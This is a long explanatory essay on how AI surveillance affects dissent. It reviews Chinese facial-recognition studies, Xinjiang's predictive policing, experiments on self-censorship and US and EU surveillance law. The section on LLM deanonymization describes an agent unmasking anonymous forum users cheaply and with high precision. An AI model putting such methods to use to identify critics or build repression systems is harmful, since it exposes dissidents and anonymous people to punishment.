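Amodei's warnings assume that people dissent less when AI is watching them, and the sceptics doubt that technology matters so much. China offers the best evidence, because its police began buying facial recognition early and its finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the contracts to estimate how much the software reduces unrest. (Cao, Li and Yue's study of censorship software has the same title but is a separate work.)

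The four economists combined three sets of Chinese records:

- For unrest, they counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using a database that draws on news reports.
- For purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of these, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.
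- For innovation, they counted the software products that the companies, 7,837 in all, registered with the industry ministry.

The study compared prefectures, local government areas that usually contain a city and its surroundings. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest broke out. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a modest real-world example of software reducing the number of people a government needs to keep control.

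### Why the economists looked at the weather

Police buy facial recognition software where there has been unrest, so simply comparing protest counts would be misleading. Suppose one city had 40 protests last year and another had five. Police in the first city buy the software, and protests fall to 30. The second city buys nothing and has five protests again. Comparing the two cities this year would suggest that the software causes protests, because the city with it has six times as many. Comparing the first city before and after would suggest that the software prevents a quarter of protests, but they might have fallen anyway after a year with unusually many.

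The economists needed something that affects unrest but is unrelated to how much software the police own, so they used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings people onto the streets. They started with 18 weather measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical method called LASSO to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. LASSO discards predictors that add little, which leaves researchers less room to pick the ones that suit their theory.

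The weather by itself predicted little. It mattered mainly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because a storm can only prevent a protest if people were planning one.

The economists then tested whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out the terms that adjust for other differences, their main estimate is:

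unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.227 × W × A

W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is how much facial-recognition AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, compared with the average. W, A and unrest are all measured in standard deviations. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, A is zero, so each extra unit of W adds 0.918 units of unrest. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, it adds 0.691, about a quarter less.

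The economists repeated the test with other things that might explain the result:

| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of the weather on unrest | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI bought by police | −25% | Barely |
| Police AI and cameras together | −62% | Yes |
| AI bought by other public bodies | −5% | No |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −1% | No |

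In the placebo test in the third row, AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had almost no effect on unrest. Rich, well-run prefectures might both buy more AI and have more contented residents. If that fully explained the results, these purchases would seem to reduce unrest too, so good local government is probably not the whole explanation. Cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce unrest either.

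The main estimate is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the test, it is statistically significant only at the looser of the usual thresholds. Given the margin of error, a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI could reduce the effect of the weather by anything from almost nothing to about half.

Although the weather is random, purchases of facial recognition are not. A police chief who buys it may also reduce dissent in other ways, such as recruiting informants or persuading a factory to pay its angry workers. The economists found that neither police hiring nor the career ambitions of local leaders explained their result, but they couldn't check everything a police force might do.

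Contracts are also an imperfect measure of surveillance. ChinaFile, an American online magazine that analysed tens of thousands of Chinese procurement notices, warns that officials don't always install what they buy or use it well. If some police forces never got their software working, its effect where it did work may be larger than the estimate.

In *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja told MIT News that the result suggests the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". That is a reasonable reading, but the data can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or the police stopped them from gathering. The economists also say they don't believe China's political stability comes mainly from AI, at least not yet. Removing a quarter of the extra unrest caused by the weather is useful to the police, but it leaves most of it in place.

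### How police contracts improve the software

The purchases also helped the companies. After its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Before the contracts, these companies had not produced software any faster than others.

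A likely reason is access to data. Facial-recognition software improves when its makers train it on more faces, and the police have street-camera footage and identity photographs that no private company could collect. Training on this data can also improve a product for shops. Companies with these contracts were also more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in similarly restless places.

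Unrest leads the police to buy software, the contracts help companies improve it, and the better software helps the police control the next unrest. The economists call this loop "AI-tocracy". It challenges the old hope that autocracies must loosen control to innovate. But the economists measured innovation by counting products, and they accept that most were small improvements, not breakthroughs. The loop might also be weaker for large language models, which companies can train on public text without help from the police.

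### Scaring a crowd or finding its organisers

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, helps explain why cameras alone did so little. The researchers used image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view photographs from 577,637 places in China. They compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of facial recognition.

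Places with the most cameras had fewer protests within 200 metres. There were signs that some protests had moved to between 200 and 400 metres away, apparently to avoid the cameras. Beyond 400 metres, the cameras made no difference. Across whole cities, more cameras had no reliable effect on the number of protests. However, cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.

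Suppose 200 workers gather outside a factory to demand unpaid wages. A camera gives the police a video of 200 strangers. Using facial recognition, the police identify five who also attended a protest last month, and officers visit those five before they can organise another. Nobody then calls the other 195 workers to the next protest, though those workers may never learn that the police used AI.

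Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* describes reports that Moscow police use facial recognition to arrest people who may be on their way to a protest.

Unlike *AI-tocracy*, the conference study doesn't use weather to separate cause from effect, so cities with facial recognition may have had fewer protests for other reasons. But its results are consistent with *AI-tocracy*'s finding that cameras do more to reduce protests when software can identify the people in the pictures, although the two studies count protests differently.

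If this explanation is right, Lian's point that surveillance is not enforcement still applies, because someone has to confront the organisers in person. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises work by Han Zhang, a researcher affiliated with the centre, on the local police and "grid workers" who act on such information. Each grid worker watches a small area, and governments used to have little idea whether these workers were really patrolling. Zhang calls his framework a "two-layer panopticon", which fits Nagawa's argument that AI can help rulers watch their own officials as well as the public.

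### What a reminder of surveillance does

Chilling effects are hard to see in protest records because nobody records what people decide not to say, but an experiment can measure some of them. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports on an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Hundreds of people had died during mass protests there in January 2022, and the authorities had arrested thousands.

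Karpa randomly divided the participants into three groups. One read that the government might be able to see what people do online, one read that encryption would protect their answers, and one read only the standard instructions. Karpa then asked everyone three sensitive questions: whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were each justified. For half the participants, the last question called the invasion a "special military operation", Russia's name for it. Everyone was also asked a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. Participants could decline to answer any question.

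The reminder of surveillance raised the share of people who declined to answer sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. The effect came mainly from the question about protest, which 28.6% of people declined to answer without the reminder and about 32.5% declined to answer with it. The reminder had no detectable effect on the harmless question, so it didn't simply make people less willing to answer the survey.

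The effect was only three points, but it came from one short text, and the people in the experiment already lived under surveillance. Even without the text, more than a quarter of them wouldn't say what they thought of protest. Years of experience had probably silenced some of these people, which the experiment can't measure. Others may just have had no opinion.

The promise of privacy made no difference. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. Participants may also have doubted that anything they wrote was anonymous, because they received their payment through their phone numbers and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document.

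The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else, though those who followed foreign media were still more willing to answer overall. Their silence may matter most, since a movement needs members who know what is going on. But the others may have reacted less because so many of them were already keeping quiet.

The experiment tested fear of government surveillance in general, using a text that wasn't specifically about AI. Declining to answer a survey is also a much smaller sacrifice than staying away from a protest. The experiment shows that people hold back when reminded that someone may be watching, but it can't show how much more they would hold back if they knew software was reading every message.

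### Countries that buy surveillance during unrest

If surveillance helps autocrats, they should want to buy it when they feel threatened. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who earlier wrote *AI-tocracy*, tested this in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), using data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215.

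Among the world's 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought more surveillance AI on average, with about 18 deals each, compared with between eight and nine for autocracies and weak democracies. But they are also richer and import more of most kinds of advanced technology. After adjusting for this, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were somewhat more likely to import surveillance AI, particularly from China.

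Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Purchases didn't rise in the two years beforehand, so the governments seem to have been reacting to the unrest. The study found no such pattern for mature democracies, for American surveillance AI, or for other advanced Chinese technology, but imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

Elections deteriorated in many of the same countries. The study measured election quality with an index that covers whether the opposition can run, the media are biased, voting is peaceful, and monitors are present. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw larger declines in election quality. The study found no such decline in mature democracies that bought it.

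These figures do not prove that buying surveillance AI caused the decline. A president determined to stay in power might buy cameras, order more rifles and take over the electoral commission in the same year. Beraja and colleagues themselves say that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less certain.

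The study also found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, only one of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. This difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in nine even if the purchases had no effect.

The study's findings fit fairly well with the sceptics' prediction that the same technology would have different effects in different countries. But the strongest test of their view was whether the surveillance came before or after elections weakened, and the study can't establish that.

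More countries are now buying surveillance technology. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, cites a 2025 report that Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia had each spent over $350 million on Chinese "safe city" programmes. Egypt's new capital has 6,000 facial-recognition cameras.

Buying surveillance equipment won't necessarily give a government China's abilities. An article in The Diplomat (2024) argues that although authoritarian importers will get better at surveillance, China's system is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation. An article published by the United States Institute of Peace similarly contrasts China and Russia with Bangladesh and Uganda, which lack disciplined security forces.

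### Xinjiang

The most severe documented case of AI surveillance is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Its predictive policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, is one of the six that Sania and colleagues compare. It combines information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and official records, and flags people for the police to investigate.

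In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform. The app directed officers towards people who used too much electricity, avoided their front door, or didn't socialise with their neighbours. Some of the rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else, were simple enough for a clerk with a list to apply, but a clerk couldn't apply them to millions of people at once.

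Official documents leaked later that year show that in one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to detention camps, which they called "education and training", and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Altogether, the authorities detained perhaps a million people or more.

This is the clearest example of a government that didn't mind false alarms. Someone flagged for using a lot of electricity might just have bought a heater, but only that person suffered for the mistake. With a more accurate system, officials might have detained fewer harmless people, or they might have found other reasons to detain them.

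Open protest by Uyghurs became very rare, and Chinese officials say there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2017. It is impossible to say how much of this the software caused. Xinjiang also had checkpoints on many streets, officials who stayed in Uyghurs' homes, and camps that could hold a large share of the adults in some villages. These might have crushed dissent without any predictive policing. *AI-tocracy* is little help here, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's government signed almost 40% of the region's police AI contracts.

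The platform helped the police quickly choose whom to target, but the repression also needed thousands of officers and guards willing to carry it out. Xinjiang is therefore better evidence of what AI surveillance can add to a large, ruthless police force than of whether software could replace one.

### Protests that happened anyway

On November 24, 2022, a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The city had been under Covid restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the firefighters. Crowds gathered in Urumqi the next day. Within days, people also protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for the censors' software to detect.

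These protests took place in a country with hundreds of millions of cameras, and some began in one of its most heavily policed cities. AI surveillance evidently can't prevent every large protest. It probably works best against small protests, which depend on a few organisers whom the police can find beforehand. When millions of people are angry about the same thing at the same time, they may hardly need organisers to protest.

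Surveillance was more useful afterwards. Police phoned or visited people who had attended, and reportedly used phone location data to find some of them. The protests soon ended, but the government also lifted most Covid restrictions, so people may have stopped because they were afraid, because they had won, or both.

Most people in videos of the Urumqi protest appeared to be Han Chinese, the country's ethnic majority. A Uyghur resident told reporters that Uyghurs were too scared to join. Both groups lived under the same cameras, but Uyghurs had far more reason to fear what the police would do with the footage. The comparison is rough because no one counted the crowd, but it suggests that the likely punishment deters people at least as much as the chance of being recognised.

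The uprising in Iran in January 2026 also took place despite AI cameras. Surveillance may still have prevented smaller protests in both countries without the public ever learning of them.

Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026) argue in *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* that protest under surveillance has shifted to forms that are harder to watch instead of disappearing. People hide their identities, manage their digital traces and gather in scattered groups. A count of street protests could therefore exaggerate how far dissent has fallen. But a movement whose members cover their faces and avoid each other's phones will find it harder to recruit strangers or agree on a leader.

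### Language models have hardly been tested

There is much less evidence on how language models affect dissent than on how facial recognition does. The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

Some evidence suggests that people in China are trying to build new censorship and surveillance systems. In 2025 a security researcher found an unprotected database of 133,000 examples that somebody had apparently gathered to help a language model flag sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. That year, OpenAI reported banning accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

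Neither case shows that anyone completed such a system, let alone that it reduced dissent. Language models would probably help the police find organisers, since people plan protests in messages before they appear in front of cameras. But frightened people don't write what they think, which has long been a problem for autocrats and would also limit what these models could find. If people responded by planning more in person, the police could lose information they now get from careless messages.

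### Why the results may differ in democracies

In China, facial recognition seems to prevent protests largely because the police can act against the people it identifies. They can warn an organiser to stay at home, or hold him for a few days without a convincing reason. In a democracy with independent courts, planning a peaceful march isn't a crime. If the police identified five people organising a peaceful protest outside a factory, they would have no lawful way to stop them from organising again. The same software would therefore probably prevent fewer protests in a democracy.

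Protests are also a poor measure of what surveillance could do to a democracy. Autocracies worry about crowds partly because their citizens can't vote them out. In a democracy, surveillance might do more damage by deterring journalists' sources and opposition candidates, which none of these studies measures. The index in the export study covers elections, but it was designed to detect abuses such as harassment of the opposition. It could easily miss an election that looked normal because the strongest candidate had decided not to run.

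The fear of being watched can change what people do even where the police are unlikely to arrest them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, though the articles were legal to read. This suggests that courts and free elections don't remove the fear, but other events may have contributed to the drop, and avoiding an article is much less serious than giving up on politics.

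It is hard to predict whether the chilling effect of AI surveillance would be larger or smaller in a democracy. People there have less to fear from their government, which should make the effect smaller. But more people speak freely, so more could stop. The Kazakh experiment can't settle this, because many people in the population it studied were already silent when it began.

The Chinese results probably apply better to countries where elections still matter but the police already ignore the courts. Officers there could visit the five organisers without worrying much about a judge, and without those organisers the opposition might lose an election.

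## Do existing laws protect people in democracies from AI surveillance?

Independent courts can protect the organisers of a peaceful march only if the law gives judges grounds to do so. American law mainly limits how the government collects information. European Union law also limits how police use facial recognition. Neither does much to restrict what software may infer from information a government already holds lawfully, and AI has made such inference much cheaper.

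### When privacy depended on cost

Much of people's privacy used to come from the difficulty of invading it. Someone who posted under a made-up name might mention their trade, their city and an old employer, but a skilled investigator needed hours to identify them from those clues, and few people were worth the effort. Tailing a car for a month took a team of officers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court noted that such pursuits used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People could therefore reasonably expect the police not to track their every movement.

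*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how much of this "practical obscurity" is left. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

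Recall is the share of findable people whom the system correctly identifies, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. A system that guesses only when it is very confident will usually have higher precision but lower recall. Police who plan to arrest people based on the results need high precision, while an agency that only wants leads could accept much lower precision.

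In another test, the researchers tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the language models found 45.1% of the matches, or about 445 people, and made four or five wrong matches. An older method, adapted from a study that identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%, or one person. The older method needs data in neat categories, whereas a language model can use a passing remark about a former job.

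Lermen and colleagues admit that the people in these tests were probably easier to identify than most, because somebody who links an account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. When they tried to match each user's posts across different film forums on Reddit, using only opinions of films, they found 2.8% of users at 99% precision. People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An anonymous critic of the government who posts every day is probably also much easier to find than one who posts once.

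The researchers also tried their agent on interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form to protect the scientists' identities. The agent attempted 33 of the interviews and seems to have identified nine scientists correctly, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

They expect wrong guesses to be no more common outside the laboratory, since a cautious system can decline to answer. But if most of the people an agency looks for have no secret account, even a low rate of wrong guesses can make a large share of the matches false. Suppose police search for the secret accounts of 1,000 people, only 100 of whom have one. If the system finds half of those accounts and wrongly assigns an account to 3% of the other 900 people, it will produce 50 correct matches and 27 false ones, so only about 65% of its matches will be correct.

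According to the researchers, the models use the same clues a good investigator would. The difference is that the models cost less. The US Constitution doesn't generally stop the police from reading public posts.

### What American police need a warrant for

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search for evidence. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the search precisely. A judge could not properly issue a warrant to read everybody's messages in case some were suspicious. The warrant rule therefore rules out most mass surveillance where it applies, and the hard legal question is what counts as a search.

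Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1970s it decided that people generally lose this expectation when they give information to a company, such as a bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied the doctrine strictly today, it would expose nearly everything on a phone, because companies store most of that data.

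*Carpenter* made an exception for phone-mast records. The Court ruled that police had carried out a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's records without a warrant. People carry their phones everywhere, so the records let police reconstruct anybody's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres during an hour around the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then three, and Google supplied the three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

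The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data didn't count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location tracking. The Court rejected both arguments on June 29, 2026. It said doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do" doesn't give the government unrestricted access to the resulting data.

NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the vote was 6–3 and that Justice Gorsuch agreed with the ruling because he considered the location record Chatrie's own property. The ruling probably won't help Chatrie, since courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. The justices also left it to a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

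Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location records from its computers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google's decision had largely ended the practice a year before the Court ruled on it. Another company could make the opposite decision, and many other apps still collect their users' locations.

In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) conclude that police now need a warrant to track a phone for any length of time. They are less sure that police need one to use number-plate readers, drones or facial recognition at a protest. The Court distinguished Chatrie's case from a 1983 case in which police followed a car with a radio beeper, partly because the beeper tracked the car only on public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose think it would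 be illogical to protect people inside a church but let the government track everyone going in and out. The Court hasn't yet said this, though judges may eventually agree.

### Recording every conversation on the street

These rules protect some conversations in public places, which matters for Amodei's claim that the government could probably record all public conversations. In the 1967 case, FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth, and the Court ruled that this was a search even though the booth stood on a street. The Wiretap Act of 1968 also makes it a crime to secretly record a conversation without a court order or the consent of at least one speaker, if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is recording.

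The law probably protects two friends who complain about the president quietly on an empty park bench, but probably not if they shout across a crowded café terrace. A programme that put a microphone on every lamp post would record both conversations, so it would probably break the law in some places even if most of what it recorded was unprotected.

A court might also object to the scale of the surveillance. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city every second during the day. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment because it let police trace almost everybody's movements over many days, even though people appeared only as dots and an officer in a plane could lawfully have looked down at the same streets. The same reasoning could apply to recording almost everybody's conversations. Amodei's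 claim is therefore debatable, although the Baltimore ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided a case like it.

The law protects people much less once the government has recordings of them. Suppose a police force lawfully holds a million hours of body-camera audio and then buys software that rates each speaker's loyalty to the president. Courts have usually asked whether the police obtained information lawfully, and have placed few limits on how they analyse it afterwards. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* suggest that judges care about what technology can reveal, but both cases concerned data the police did not yet have.

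The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would forbid the government from punishing people for their loyalty scores. The score itself would be harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over the US Army's surveillance of political activists because the plaintiffs complained only that the programme discouraged people from speaking, and hadn't shown that the Army had done anything specific to harm them. A person whose score never led to an arrest or a lost job might have the same difficulty, even if fear of the score had stopped him from criticising the government.

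### Buying data instead of demanding it

US agencies can sometimes buy personal data that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain, a gap in the law known as the data-broker loophole. A weather app or a game, for example, records where its users are and shares the data with advertising companies, and brokers collect and sell it.

Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* lists several federal agencies that have reportedly bought location data, including the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Customs and Border Protection bought it from the broker Venntel. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union published some of that agency's data, which contained hundreds of thousands of locations and was only a small fraction of what the agency could obtain. No judge has to approve such purchases in advance. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* says agencies use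 the data to carry out what amount to warrantless geofence searches.

An agency could buy a list of the phones that were near a courthouse on the day of a demonstration. The list would usually identify each phone by an advertising number instead of its owner's name, but the phone's movements can still reveal the owner. A phone that is at one house every night and at a school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of phone data. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has argued that using advertising numbers instead of names removes any Fourth Amendment problem.

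Agencies argue more convincingly that they should be able to buy data that any company can buy. But the police, unlike companies, can arrest people, and someone who shares their location with a weather app hasn't obviously agreed to share it with the police. Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* supports requiring a warrant, because payment shouldn't change whether information is private. Amodei has cited government purchases of personal data as one reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

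*Chatrie* didn't decide the question, and the courts may take years to do so. People rarely learn that an agency bought their data, so few can sue. Chatrie's case took seven years to reach the Supreme Court even though the police had openly applied for a warrant.

Congress could act sooner by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass such a law in July 2026, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January. In 2025, Montana restricted such purchases by its state and local agencies, but that law doesn't bind ICE or the FBI.

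### Americans' messages in a foreign intelligence database

Section 702, the law that lets American agencies monitor foreigners abroad with the help of telecoms companies, also exposes many Americans to surveillance. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general procedures, which a secret court reviews once a year, but the government doesn't need a court order for each target. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agencies collect the messages of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. If one of these people writes to a cousin in Chicago, the agencies collect the cousin's replies too.

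Officials can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. CyberScoop (2026) calls this the law's most controversial feature. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that an FBI analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that foreigners might be trying to influence the campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to satisfy the rules. Congress tightened the law in 2024, but critics told CyberScoop that the effect was hard to measure.

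ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains that supporters consider the programme essential for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily briefing depends on it, according to Michigan Public. These are serious benefits, but they don't settle whether officials should need a warrant to look for Americans in the data, since a warrant rule wouldn't change the collection of foreigners' messages.

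Congress couldn't agree in 2026 on a long-term renewal of Section 702, a surveillance authority. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the House had passed a three-year renewal with criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement. The Senate declined to take it up, and Congress passed short extensions instead. On June 11 the House failed to pass another extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 expired the next day.

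Surveillance under Section 702 did not stop, because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The secret court reportedly approved the programme for a year in March 2026. Once the existing orders expire, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

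*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the final date as March 17, 2027. Section 702 was still expired in late November. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed doing so without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

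One of the competing bills, H.R. 8035, would bring Section 702 back unchanged. Another, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search the data using terms linked to an American. This would substantially protect against an analyst who types in an activist's name, but it might be less effective against a language model that reads every stored message and reports anything suspicious. The model could flag the cousin in Chicago without anyone searching for her. Unless Congress or the courts treat that as a search for an American, officials might not need a warrant to read the result.

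### How the government looked for student protesters

American immigration enforcement is a recent example of a democracy searching for people by their political views. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The effort, which officials called "Catch and Revoke", aimed to find apparent supporters of Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023, and revoke their visas.

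Much of what is known about the search comes from a trial that July, after associations of university teachers and Middle East scholars sued. An official from ICE's investigative branch testified that a team of analysts had received about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists people it accuses of hatred towards Israel, the United States or Jews. The analysts looked into the names and wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. They sent the reports to the State Department, which could revoke a person's visa or declare them deportable.

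Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. Plain-clothes agents, some wearing masks, arrested her on the street in March 2025. She spent about six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release.

The government said that a visa was a privilege and that the country shouldn't host foreigners who supported terrorists or harassed Jewish students. It relied partly on a law that allows the secretary of state to have a noncitizen deported whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. It also denied having any policy of deporting people for their opinions.

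In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by singling out a few noncitizens for their pro-Palestinian speech to frighten others into silence. He also ruled that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. Some professors had testified that they stopped attending protests or gave up travel or writing plans. Their fear resembles the fear that Karpa's experiment detected in Kazakhstan, but in the United States courts could still rule against the government.

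The protection was slow and incomplete. Young ruled six months after the first arrests, and other judges have been less helpful to those arrested. In January 2026 an appeals court decided that the judge who had freed Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of protests at Columbia University, lacked authority to hear his case at that stage.

The First Amendment limited how officials could punish people, but the Fourth Amendment didn't prevent the analysts from reading public posts and websites. It is unclear how much AI contributed. The evidence at trial described mostly human work, and the analysts started from a list someone else had made. A language model could check millions of accounts instead of 5,000, and tools like those Lermen and colleagues tested might extend the search to people who post anonymously.

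ICE has also used information that immigrants gave to other parts of the government. In 2025 it asked the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. Officials said they needed the addresses for criminal investigations. A judge ruled in November that the tax agency had broken a law protecting the confidentiality of tax returns, but in February 2026 appeals judges in a separate case refused to block the agreement behind the transfers. People could use the confidentiality law to challenge the transfer, but only after ICE had received the data.

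### Facial recognition on American and European streets

No US federal law specifically regulates how police use facial recognition. ICE agents have an app called Mobile Fortify that lets them photograph a person's face with a phone and compare it with government databases. The news site 404 Media, which revealed Mobile Fortify in 2025, later reported that the app had given agents two different names for the same woman during an operation in Oregon. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, defends the app as a lawful way to identify people during enforcement operations.

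The European Union's AI Act has much more detailed rules:

| Use of AI | Rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police scan faces live in a public place | Banned, apart from the exceptions in the next row |
| Police look live for a missing person or certain crime victims, a suspect in a listed serious crime, or someone who poses an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism | Allowed if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves |
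| Police search recorded footage for a suspect | Allowed, usually with approval within 48 hours |
| Anyone builds a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras | Banned |
| Anyone uses faces or other biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or religion | Banned, with a narrow exception for sorting lawfully obtained data |

The bans took effect in February 2025. In an urgent case, police may start a live search before getting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they have to stop and delete the results. They may search only for particular people, so an officer can't lawfully turn on the system at a rally to find out who came.

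The rules on recorded footage are weaker, even though a government can do much the same damage by identifying protesters the next morning. Police don't need the special approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to a crime. The Act does forbid them to search footage indiscriminately, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding or a missing person. But those safeguards belong to the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and the member governments supported a new date of December 2, 2027. The proposal left the ban on live scanning in place.

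The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for national security. An intelligence service looking for extremists may therefore not have to follow the rules that apply to police looking for a thief. Other European privacy and human rights laws could still apply, but a government that called its opponents a security threat would have a reason to have its intelligence service watch them instead of the police.

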